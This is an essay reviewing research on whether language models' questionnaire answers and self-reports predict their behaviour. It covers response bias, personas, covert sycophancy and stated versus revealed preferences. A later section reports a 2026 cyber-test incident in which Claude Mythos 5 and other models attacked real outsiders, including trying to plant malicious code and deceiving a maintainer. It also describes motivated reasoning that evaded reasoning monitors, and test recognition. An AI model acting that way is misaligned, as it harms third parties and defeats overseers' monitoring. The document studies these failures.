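The inside of the skull follows the brain much more closely than the outside does. In *Are endocasts reliable proxies for brains?*, Dumoncel, Subsol and colleagues (2020) compared the inner surface of the skull with the surface of the brain in five living people. The two differed by less than 2 mm over much of the lower part of the head, and about 80% of the furrows on the inner skull had a counterpart on the brain within 10 mm. The match was poorer at the top. Five people is a small sample, but the result suggests that most of the local detail disappears between the inner and outer surfaces of the bone. Parker Jones and colleagues suggested studying the inner surface in future work, though they thought researchers would do better to study the brain.

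Even a perfect view of the brain would not have helped Gall much. Marek and colleagues correlated features of children's brains with 41 measures, including cognitive ability and mental health. The median correlation was 0.01, and the largest one that held up in new data was 0.16. *From big associations to big practices* reports little to no evidence of robust links in large samples between brain structure and personality, which is closer to what Gall had in mind. Injuries to particular regions can change behaviour dramatically, as Broca's patient showed, but ordinary differences between healthy brains tell us very little about the people who have them.

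*Shared heritability of human face and brain shape* (Naqvi, Sleyp and colleagues, 2021) found 472 regions of the genome that influence brain shape, 76 of which also influence face shape. It did not detect significant overlap between these shared signals and the genetic variants that affect behaviour and cognition. The genetic link between face and brain shape therefore does not appear to extend to behaviour and cognition, and the 76 shared regions alone do not show that faces reveal minds.

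A chain of moderate correlations can produce a weak correlation from end to end. If each stage affects only the next and all the relationships are linear, the end-to-end correlation is the product of the correlations along the way. Three correlations of 0.5, each respectable by the standards of psychology, give 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the first stage explains less than 2% of the variance in the last. If any correlation in the chain is zero, the end-to-end correlation is also zero.

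Anyone relying on a proxy that depends on several links can therefore test each link separately to find the weak one. They should also test directly whether the proxy tracks the thing it stands for, because the two may share a cause that the theory leaves out, as in the nutrition example.

The same approach works for a language model's manner. A company that trusts a model because it sounds considerate is assuming that the model sounds that way in most conversations, that models which sound considerate also put users' interests first when asked to choose, and that a model which does so in a short test will do the same during a long task. Researchers can test each assumption in a separate experiment, or they can directly compare many models' tone with their conduct on the long task. If they find no relationship, the separate experiments can show whether the tone was inconsistent, the choices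 were unrelated to the tone, or the good choices did not last.

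## Personality questionnaires given to 56 language models

A personality questionnaire is a more formal way to judge a language model than going by its tone. The researcher shows the model a statement such as "I worry about things", asks it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the statement describes it, and averages many ratings into a score. The score is meaningful only if the ratings depend on the content of the statements.

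In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 chat models a 300-item personality inventory that 20,993 people had already completed. It measures the "Big Five", the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). They also gave the models 24 measures of risk-taking, which a separate group of 1,507 people had completed. Counting each Big Five trait as one instrument, there were 29 instruments in total. Each question came in a new conversation, so a model could not match its answer to earlier ones.

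### Forward and reverse items

Psychologists call "I worry about things" a forward-keyed item because agreeing with it raises a neuroticism score. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreeing lowers the score. On a 1 to 5 scale, the researcher subtracts each answer to a reverse-keyed item from 6 before computing the score, so a 5 becomes a 1.

Mixing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items helps to expose response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or to pick one labelled option, regardless of the question. If every item is forward-keyed, someone who agrees with everything gets the same score as a real worrier. A reverse-keyed item such as "I keep my cool" distinguishes them, because the worrier will disagree with it and the habitual agreer will still agree. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* had already reported that models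 often agree with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted".

Choice tasks have the same problem. If the riskier of two gambles is always option B, a model that tends to pick B will look like a risk-taker. To tell a preference for B from a preference for risk, the researcher has to make option A the riskier one in about half of the problems.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues describe each answer with a simple equation:

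x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer and m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The respondent's level of the trait is θ, and b is their bias, which is positive if they lean towards agreeing. The keying, k, is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item, and ε is random noise, which largely cancels out over many items.

Let F be a respondent's average raw answer to the forward items and R the average raw answer to the reverse items. Leaving out the noise, the equation gives:

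- F = θ + b
- R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

- trait = m + (F − R)/2
- bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Take a model that answers 4 to everything and a person who answers 4 to forward items and 2 to reverse items.

| | F | R | Trait | Bias | Score from forward items only | Score from reverse items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
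| Model | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A questionnaire with only forward items would give both the model and the person a score of 4, which is high. One with only reverse items would give the model a 2, which is low, and the person still a 4. A researcher could therefore make this model look anxious or calm by choosing which items to include. Phrenologists had a similar freedom when one organ gave the wrong answer and they looked for a second.

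The equation leaves out some answering habits. A model that answers 3 to every statement gets a bias of 0 and a trait level of 3, the same scores as a person of average temperament who read each statement carefully. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller version would include a preference for the midpoint or for extreme answers.

### How people and models differed

The averages F and R will be negatively correlated if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively correlated if they differ mainly in bias.

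The correlation was negative for all five traits in people, ranging from −0.69 for agreeableness to −0.82 for neuroticism, but positive for all five in the models, ranging from +0.61 for agreeableness to +0.81 for extraversion.

These correlations can be converted into shares of variance. If trait and bias are independent, both F and R have a variance equal to the trait variance plus the bias variance. Their covariance is the bias variance minus the trait variance. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation, ρ, and rearranging gives:

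share due to bias = (1 + ρ)/2

For neuroticism, the models' correlation of +0.68 means that bias made up 84% of the variation between them, while people's correlation of −0.82 means that it made up 9%. Across the five traits, bias made up 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% between people.

Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 items. Excluding them lowers the models' correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74, so the share due to bias is still about 78–87%.

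Some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing. Meyer and colleagues argue that this makes sycophancy an unlikely cause, because training models to please users should push most of them in the same direction. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found a similar split on yes-or-no questions, where some current models strongly favoured yes and others no. Nobody has yet explained what causes these leanings.

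One possible contributor is that many items make little sense for a chatbot. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* gave seven questionnaires to nine models in English and Chinese, and 13% of items still had no valid answer after repeated attempts. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share was 38%. On one questionnaire, it reached 36% for extraversion items, compared with under 4% for items about dominance or sadistic impulses. Meyer and colleagues told their models to return only a valid option, and their software forced the open models to do so. A model that has to rate "I like to go to parties" may just give the number it tends to produce.

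### Why a biased questionnaire can look reliable

Psychologists often judge a questionnaire's reliability by its internal consistency, meaning how closely the answers to its items go together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For n items whose average correlation with one another is r, it is:

α = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.61 have an alpha of 6.1/6.49, or 0.94. Researchers conventionally call anything above 0.9 excellent.

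Bias alone can produce that figure. Suppose ten models do not differ in neuroticism but vary in how readily they agree, and they answer ten forward items. Models that lean towards agreeing will give high answers to all ten, and those that lean towards disagreeing will give low ones, so the items will correlate.

Now suppose five of the items are reverse-keyed. The models answer as before, but the researcher flips their answers to those five. Of the 45 pairs of items, the 20 with the same keying still correlate at +0.61, while the 25 with opposite keying now correlate at −0.61. The average correlation is −5/45 × 0.61, or about −0.07, so the questionnaire no longer looks reliable.

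The models' results followed this pattern closely. On instruments with few or no reverse items, the average correlation between items was 0.61, and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and on one task alpha was −0.52. Across all 29 instruments, the share of reverse items correlated at −0.95 with internal consistency. In people, that correlation was −0.41, and balanced instruments remained consistent.

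Meyer and colleagues checked several other explanations. The pattern held in ten variations of the procedure, including one that reversed the order of the answer scale. Reverse items often contain a "not", which language models can mishandle, but leaving out the items with negations barely changed the Big Five correlations.

The risk-taking tasks showed the same pattern as the questionnaires, so replacing a questionnaire with a behavioural test does not remove the problem if the test consists of labelled options.

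Answers can also be too consistent when models imitate people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models complete a Lithuanian workplace survey in the roles of real employees. The simulated employees used a narrower range of the answer scale than the real ones, and their answers were more consistent with one another, which can make reliability statistics look better than the human data would justify.

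### How far this applies to leading models

Of the 56 models, 46 were open, meaning anyone can download them. These open models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training, and half had 7.5 billion or fewer. Most chatbot users use much more capable models.

Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The correlation between size and bias ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across the five traits, and none was statistically significant. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be significant, so size may have a modest effect that this sample was too small to establish.

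The other ten were proprietary models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok that Meyer and colleagues tested in April and May 2026. They were less biased than the open models. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion. The correlations between their forward and reverse answers were weaker than the open models' but still well outside the human range.

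Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average of all the human respondents. On their index of bias across several questionnaires, the average human profile scores 0.09, the proprietary models 0.23 and the open models 0.48. This comparison makes the gap look larger because people who habitually agree and people who habitually disagree cancel out in an average of thousands. Many individual people would also look biased beside that average, so the comparison with the median person is fairer.

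The share due to bias also depends on how much the models differ in the trait. If ten models all had an agreeableness of 4.5 and differed only in bias, bias would account for all the variation in their scores, even though all ten had answered as agreeable. Most models in Meyer and colleagues' panel instead clustered near the midpoint of each trait, but the example may be closer to the truth for leading models. Most of the nine models in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures*, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored high on agreeableness and concern for fairness and low on dominance and sadistic impulses. A fixed habit of agreeing would not easily produce that combination, so these models were probably responding to the content of the items.

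The models' profiles were also stable enough over five repetitions to identify which model had produced each one. This does not show whether the differences between models were traits, because a model's bias is stable too.

The 81–90% figure is therefore good evidence about small open models but weak evidence about the leading proprietary ones, because ten models are too few for a reliable estimate.

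### Models that play a character

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models a 300-item inventory of the same kind and found that some produced reliable and valid personality scores. The 2025 version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits this finding to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

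Those prompts asked the model to answer as one of 50 characters, such as someone who works in an animal shelter and loves mushroom ravioli. Combining the character descriptions with five ways of introducing each statement and five wordings of the answer scale gave 1,250 prompts, and so 1,250 scores per model for each trait. The researchers looked for patterns among these scores.

GPT-4o's scores on the long inventory correlated at 0.90 on average with its scores for the same traits on a separate 44-item inventory, while the correlation for the base versions of Llama 2 was about zero. GPT-4o's scores also correlated much more strongly with the same trait on the other inventory than with different traits, whereas a general habit of agreeing would tend to link all the traits. Flan-PaLM 62B's reliability on the long inventory was in the mid to high 0.90s. In Meyer and colleagues' inventory, 40–60%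 of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, so bias alone should have produced reliability near zero on a questionnaire like this.

Serapio-García and colleagues measured real differences between characters played by the same model, not differences between models. Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models that had no character to play. If an actor answers a questionnaire consistently as a shy librarian and then as a loud salesman, the answers show the actor's skill but not whether the actor is shy.

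In another experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues used 104 adjectives to set a trait at one of nine levels, for example by telling a model that it was extremely talkative. The model then completed the inventory and, separately, wrote social media posts, and software rated the personality expressed in the posts. The inventory scores and the ratings had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. But the same instruction shaped both the answers and the posts, so the correlation mainly shows that the model followed it in both. A company could use this result to check whether its chatbot had adopted an assigned persona, but not to find out what the model does without one.

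Kocielnik and colleagues also found that assigning personas raised the reliability of Big Five scores to human levels, though the scores still hardly predicted behaviour. Serapio-García likewise warns in *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge) that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then "behave aggressively" in real tasks with the same prompts.

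### Differences that are not bias

Meyer and colleagues leave open the possibility that models have stable dispositions that human questionnaires fail to capture. Wulff, one of Meyer's co-authors, had already found some evidence of stable differences. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or moral each word is. Five repetitions produced about 75 million ratings.

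The researchers split each rating into four parts: the part shared across models, the model's general tendency to rate high or low (bias), its particular response to that word, and noise. Suppose one model rates "storm" 6 and "party" 7 for excitement, and a second rates them 7 and 8. The second model may have a bias toward rating everything a point higher. If a third model rates them 7 and 6, a constant shift can't explain the reversed order. If that difference persists over repeated ratings, it comes from the model's particular response to those words rather than from noise.

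Views particular to each model accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. The models' shared views accounted for another 32.1%, and bias and noise made up the rest. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other 13 scales than from another model's, so they formed a coherent pattern.

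This is good evidence that models can differ in ways that response bias doesn't explain. But unusual opinions about words are very different from values, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences also appear in fuller contexts or in behaviour.

Standard personality traits seem to be a poor way of finding such differences. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave 244 models a Big Five inventory, adapted because the original human wording did not suit language models. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or more, making them effectively one trait. Comparisons with base models suggested that post-training had moved the scores towards socially desirable answers. If developers train most models to describe themselves as the same kind of pleasant assistant,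 their questionnaire scores will differ little.

Writing new questions does not necessarily solve this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) presents a questionnaire about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests. All five of its scales were internally consistent, with an alpha of at least 0.93, but the scores barely correlated with people's ratings of the models' behaviour.

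### Models that can recognise the test

Reverse items expose a respondent who ignores the content of the statements, but not one who consistently gives flattering answers. A model might agree with "I help others" and disagree with "I ignore others" just because those answers sound good. The equations would give it a high trait score and no bias. Meyer and colleagues accept that their analysis counts socially desirable answering as trait.

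Many models have the knowledge needed to answer this way. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four popular questionnaires. The models identified which trait an item measured with an average accuracy score of 0.95 out of 1. The stronger ones could also score the answers correctly, including those to reverse items. When asked for answers that would produce a particular score, GPT-5 missed the target by an average of 0.11 points per item, while the older GPT-4o missed by 0.72.

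Han and colleagues attribute this to questionnaires leaking into the training data. Some leakage is likely, since these questionnaires are widely available online and GPT-5 could fill in the missing key word in 79% of items. But a model that had never seen a questionnaire could work out that "is talkative" measures extraversion. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's workplace survey, models also reproduced at most 4.7% of items word for word, and how much a model could recite was unrelated to how human its answers looked.

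Replacing familiar items with new ones would therefore prevent recall, but a capable model can still infer what a new question measures and which answer sounds best.

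## What models say about themselves set against what they do

A model's questionnaire answers can be consistent and free of response bias but still unrelated to its behaviour. To check whether they are related, researchers have to give the same model a task in which the measured trait should affect what it does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 assistant models two questionnaires and a set of tasks adapted from psychology. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All are now old, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

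One questionnaire measured the Big Five traits, and the other measured self-regulation, which is how well someone controls impulses and sticks to goals. The researchers ran everything 27 times per model, with three runs for each combination of three prompts and three output randomness settings.

### Six traits and four kinds of behaviour

The tasks covered four kinds of behaviour.

- **Risk-taking:** In a card game, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
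- **Social bias:** The model matched names typical of two social groups with pleasant or unpleasant words.
- **Honesty:** The model answered factual questions, half of which included invented things, and gave its confidence in each answer twice. One score measured how well its confidence matched its accuracy, and another how well its two confidence ratings agreed.
- **Sycophancy:** The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion attached. The score measured how often it switched to the user's side.

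The researchers used earlier studies of people to predict the direction of most of the links between traits and tasks. For example, more extraverted people tend to take more risks, and people with more self-regulation tend to stereotype less.

About 24% of the links tested between self-descriptions and behaviour were statistically significant. If the two were unrelated, about 5% would be significant by chance, so some of the links may be real. But repeated runs of one model may also resemble each other more than the statistics allowed for, which would produce too many significant results.

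About 24 of every 100 links were significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction expected from people. The rest ran the opposite way. For these links, anyone who used human psychology to interpret a model's questionnaire would have got the direction right about as often as by chance.

Han and colleagues also compared six base models with their assistant versions. Post-training made the models' self-descriptions more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. It also made them significantly steadier on five of the six traits, but they were still a poor guide to what the assistant models did.

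### The exception, and whether people are the right yardstick

For each model, the researchers calculated what share of the links pointed in the human direction, including links too weak to be significant. Most models scored close to 50%. Some of the larger ones scored higher, with 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, the largest Qwen model.

Only the largest Qwen model had a 95% interval entirely above 50%. If all 12 models were at chance, the probability of at least one such result would still be about 26% (1 − 0.975¹²). The larger models scored higher, which is a reason to think the result was not just luck, but 12 models are too few to settle the question.

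These single-model figures are also limited because Han and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each model, comparing only different runs of that model. If a model calls itself agreeable in all 27 runs and gives in to the user in all 27, its self-description is accurate, but the regression can't detect a link because neither score varies. A figure near 50% therefore doesn't prove that a model's self-description is wrong.

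Links between traits and task behavior in humans are a questionable standard for judging models' self-ratings. A self-rating is useful if its link to behavior holds in new cases, whichever direction the link runs. Suppose models that call themselves agreeable are consistently *less* sycophantic than others, because the same training taught them to be kind and to stand by their answers. This would be a mismatch by the human standard, but the self-ratings would still help predict sycophancy.

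That defence would be stronger if the models had shown a consistent pattern of their own, but the direction of most links changed with the task, the size of the model and the company that made it. I think the 52% figure is good evidence against applying human norms to these models, and weaker evidence that their self-descriptions carry no information.

### Telling a model to be agreeable

Han and colleagues then instructed the models to adopt an agreeable persona and measured self-rated agreeableness and sycophancy, which tend to go together in people. The persona's reported effect was β = 3.95 on the self-rating and β = 0.03 on sycophancy.

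These figures come from logistic regressions, which the researchers used to estimate, from a model's scores, the odds that it had received the persona instruction. Suppose the odds are even for a run with average scores. If self-rated agreeableness is one standard deviation higher, the odds rise to e^3.95, or about 52 to 1, a 98% chance. If the sycophancy score is one standard deviation higher instead, the odds rise only to e^0.03, or 1.03 to 1, a 51% chance. The instruction therefore showed much more clearly in the models' self-ratings than in how often they gave in.

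Across three ways of writing the persona, β ranged from 3.6 to 4.4 for the self-rating and from −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy. Some of the sycophancy effects were statistically significant, but the largest would raise a 50% chance of sycophancy only to 58%. A second persona, high in self-regulation, raised self-ratings of that trait but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

In Serapio-García and colleagues' experiment, the traits assigned to a model did show up in its social media posts as well as its questionnaire answers. A persona may therefore change how a model writes much more than it changes what the model decides. But a model told to be agreeable can still disagree with a user politely, which partly explains why the instruction had only a weak effect on sycophancy.

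### Stated and revealed preferences

Broad personality traits predict particular acts poorly, even in people. It may be fairer to ask a model about its priorities, such as whether it puts truthfulness above privacy, and then see which it favours when they conflict. This compares the model's stated and revealed preferences, the terms economists use for what people say they would choose and what they actually choose.

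Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the stated and revealed preferences of 24 models. They used a list of 16 values that other researchers had compiled from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. For stated preferences, they asked each model which of two values it ranked higher. For revealed preferences, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions that served different values. They then measured how closely the two resulting rankings of the 16 values correlated.

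The correlation depended heavily on which answers the researchers allowed. For Llama 3.1 405B, it was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, although its choices in the dilemmas did not change.

Suppose, for example, that a model firmly ranks truthfulness above 5 of the other 15 values and has no preference about the remaining 10. If it can say that it has no preference, only the first 5 comparisons count, and truthfulness wins 100% of them. If it has to choose every time, it picks arbitrarily in the other 10, and truthfulness might win from 2 to 8 of those. Its overall win rate could then be anything from 47% to 87%, and its place in the ranking would depend partly on chance.

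Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings that produced the higher correlation. The models gave such answers to between 48% and 100% of the abstract questions, so a correlation of 0.7 describes only the comparisons on which a model took a side. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few definite choices remained to rank the values properly.

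The most informative version depends on how people will use the model. A model running a company's computer systems often has to act one way or another, so the forced choice is more realistic. If it can stop and ask a person, "depends" is a real option and may be the best one.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by including a model's own stated ranking of values in its instructions. This often widened the gap, and did so consistently for Claude models. A model can evidently produce a ranking and then fail to apply it, even when its instructions include that ranking.

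### Choices the models had to carry out

A model's choice in an invented dilemma has no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to an earlier study that used trolley problems, and it applies equally to the dilemmas in *Mind the Gap*. Their own study offered 20 models pairs of tasks and required each model to do the one it picked.

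In one experiment, models could choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. The models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when both required the same amount of text. This difference was larger in more capable models.

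Another experiment used everyday questions from Quora, along with some synthetic ones. This is a less obvious test than a questionnaire, because neither of two ordinary questions is clearly the better-sounding choice.

The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues report an effect of −310 points on the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings. This means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this avoidance covert sycophancy. A test that only checks whether a model's answers are honest would not detect it, because the model avoids the question.

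However, a model that avoids a question when it can choose another might still answer truthfully if it had no alternative. The measure also depends on how accurate the labels are. Language models decided which questions had unwelcome answers, and their agreement across all the features they labelled was moderate, at 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Wang and colleagues also report that nearly every model preferred "leisure" questions to questions from Quora users. To make the leisure questions, they let models write about whatever they liked, then had a language model work out questions that would lead to similar texts. The models also preferred well-written questions, so they may have chosen the leisure questions partly because they were better written.

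### The July 2026 cyber test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found a much more serious case while testing how well seven models could hack. The models had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in all. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

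Mythos 5 did 43 of the 122 runs, more than most of the other models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of those runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run out of 35 (3%). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people in the process. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

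The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off, so the public could not have used the models in this form. Nobody had told the models not to target outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible within the rules. But Mythos 5 behaved this way in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

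During the worst run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. If this was an honest mistake, correcting it should have changed the model's behaviour.

### Replaying the decision with better information

AISI (2026) published the results of its follow-up investigation on 23 October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the decision in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before a key step in the attack, removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications. Each clarification stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the internet was real.

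They let the model continue the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access made up the responses to its actions. In separate runs from the same summaries, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and about what the rules allowed.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, so its true rate of continuing is unlikely to be below about 86%. The researchers counted either preparing or attempting an attack as continuing.

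Adding a section that told the model not to attack had a much larger effect, reducing the number to 3 out of 25. Mythos 5 could therefore stop, and it usually did when given this instruction. Information that the target was a real person did not usually make it stop, even though the model could draw the right conclusion from that information when asked.

Mythos 5's judgment that the attack would be harmful did not, strictly speaking, contradict its behavior, because it was not a prediction that the model would not attack. A smoker can likewise sincerely say that smoking is harmful. But people ask a model about right and wrong largely to predict how it will act, and in this case their prediction would have been wrong.

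The answers also didn't show which models would carry out the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same experiment on six other models, all of which consistently said that the attack would cause harm. Five of them often carried it out anyway, and only Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

As in *Mind the Gap*, the size of the gap between answers and behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch. The other models also started from Mythos 5's summary, so they were taking over an attack already under way and might have been less likely to start one.

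### How newer models behaved

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models from an earlier point, using 100 simulated hacking challenges. They measured how often each model reached the last stage of an unsanctioned attack on an outsider.

| Model | Runs reaching the last stage | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Rarely suspected a test of its alignment (2% of runs) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Usually stated that its tools' results were fabricated (89%) |
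| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Most runs ended early because they became too long |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Sometimes stated that its tools' results were fabricated (24%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Same as Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Same as Opus 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Mostly cited practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than its predecessors. GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. GPT-5.5 might attack if attacking were easier.

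These stated reasons are also self-reports, so they need the same caution. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on the models' reasoning and had no clear way to verify it.

### Why the answers and the actions came apart

Mythos 5 may have behaved this way because it thought the targets were fictional. They were fictional in the replays, so a model that said so was right. But it behaved the same way in July, when the targets were real, and its reasons for thinking they were fictional were poor. It often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, although the year was 2026.

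Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. The researchers think Mythos 5 used a form of motivated reasoning, perhaps because its training rewarded finishing tasks more than weighing evidence fairly. Lack of ability is a less likely cause, because less capable Claude models made these errors less often.

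Another explanation is that training in good behaviour carried over well to answering direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. Mythos 5 could then give the right answer when asked about the subject but fail to consider it while working. The models' written reasoning partly fits this, since only 11–57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model, included any explicit thought about real-world harm. Both explanations could be true, and separating them would require knowing more about how Anthropic trained the model.

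Anthropic's own experience shows the risk of taking such reasoning at face value. In other cyber tests, Claude models broke into real systems after a setup error connected them to the internet. Claude wrote in its reasoning that the targets were part of a simulation, and Anthropic first reported that Claude appeared to have believed this. In September, Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

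By then, Anthropic had tested the explanation by showing individual pieces of evidence from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the model had been during the task. Mythos 5's account of its own actions also depended partly on its stated audience, as it was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

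Misleading reasoning can also cause automated safety checks to fail. Anthropic found that a monitor that checked a model's reasoning for sabotage and recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning would have led it to conclude that no real systems were involved. A monitor that checked only the actions would have avoided that problem but might have been worse at telling a legitimate exercise from a real attack.

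It is also unclear why newer Claude models behaved better. Anthropic suggests that training improved, and reports that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test the model had not trained on. Järviniemi and colleagues think the newer models may instead have become better at recognising when someone is testing their alignment.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's 100 challenges, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never completed an attack. Watching what a model does is better than asking it, but a low rate in one test is weak evidence of how the model will behave in another situation, especially if it detected that it was being tested.

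## Asking models to predict their own behaviour

In the Mythos 5 replays, the model was asked whether an act was harmful. Researchers can instead ask a model how often it would act that way. Accurate forecasts would be very useful because developers can test only a small fraction of the situations a model will encounter. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared such forecasts with measured behaviour and checked whether the behaviour could be forecast equally well without asking the model about itself.

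Their study covers nine evaluations. Five use short exchanges to measure factual knowledge, sycophancy, lying under pressure, demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole, and reward hacking, which here means picking an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points. The other four have the model act as an agent and measure how often it uses forbidden tools under pressure, breaks an airline's rules, hands a customer over to human staff, or resorts to acts such as blackmail when its goals are threatened.

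Blandfort and Pawar compared 15 ways of predicting what a language model would do. They tested these on six small and medium-sized models and on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran the last three with reasoning on and off, which made 12 entries in total.

### Conditions, rates and noise ceilings

Each evaluation is divided into types of situation, called conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is one exam subject. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions on that subject, and after each answer the user insists that a different option is right. The measured rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons.

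A prediction method has to supply a rate for every condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A high score means the method predicts higher rates where the model gives way more often, even if all its predictions are too low. A method that predicts the same rate everywhere scores zero.

Even perfect forecasts would not reach a correlation of 1 with the measured rates, because those rates contain chance error. Suppose a model's true rate of giving way averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across subjects. If each measured rate comes from 20 answers, chance adds error with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Real differences then make up 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.11²), or about 64%, of the variance in the measured rates. Someone who knew every true rate would reach a correlation of about √0.64, or 0.8, which is called the noise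 ceiling.

Blandfort and Pawar estimated a ceiling for each model-evaluation pair. They dropped pairs with a ceiling below about 0.71, where noise outweighs real differences, and pairs where the rates did not vary. That left 93 of the 108.

### Llama 3.3 70B under pushback

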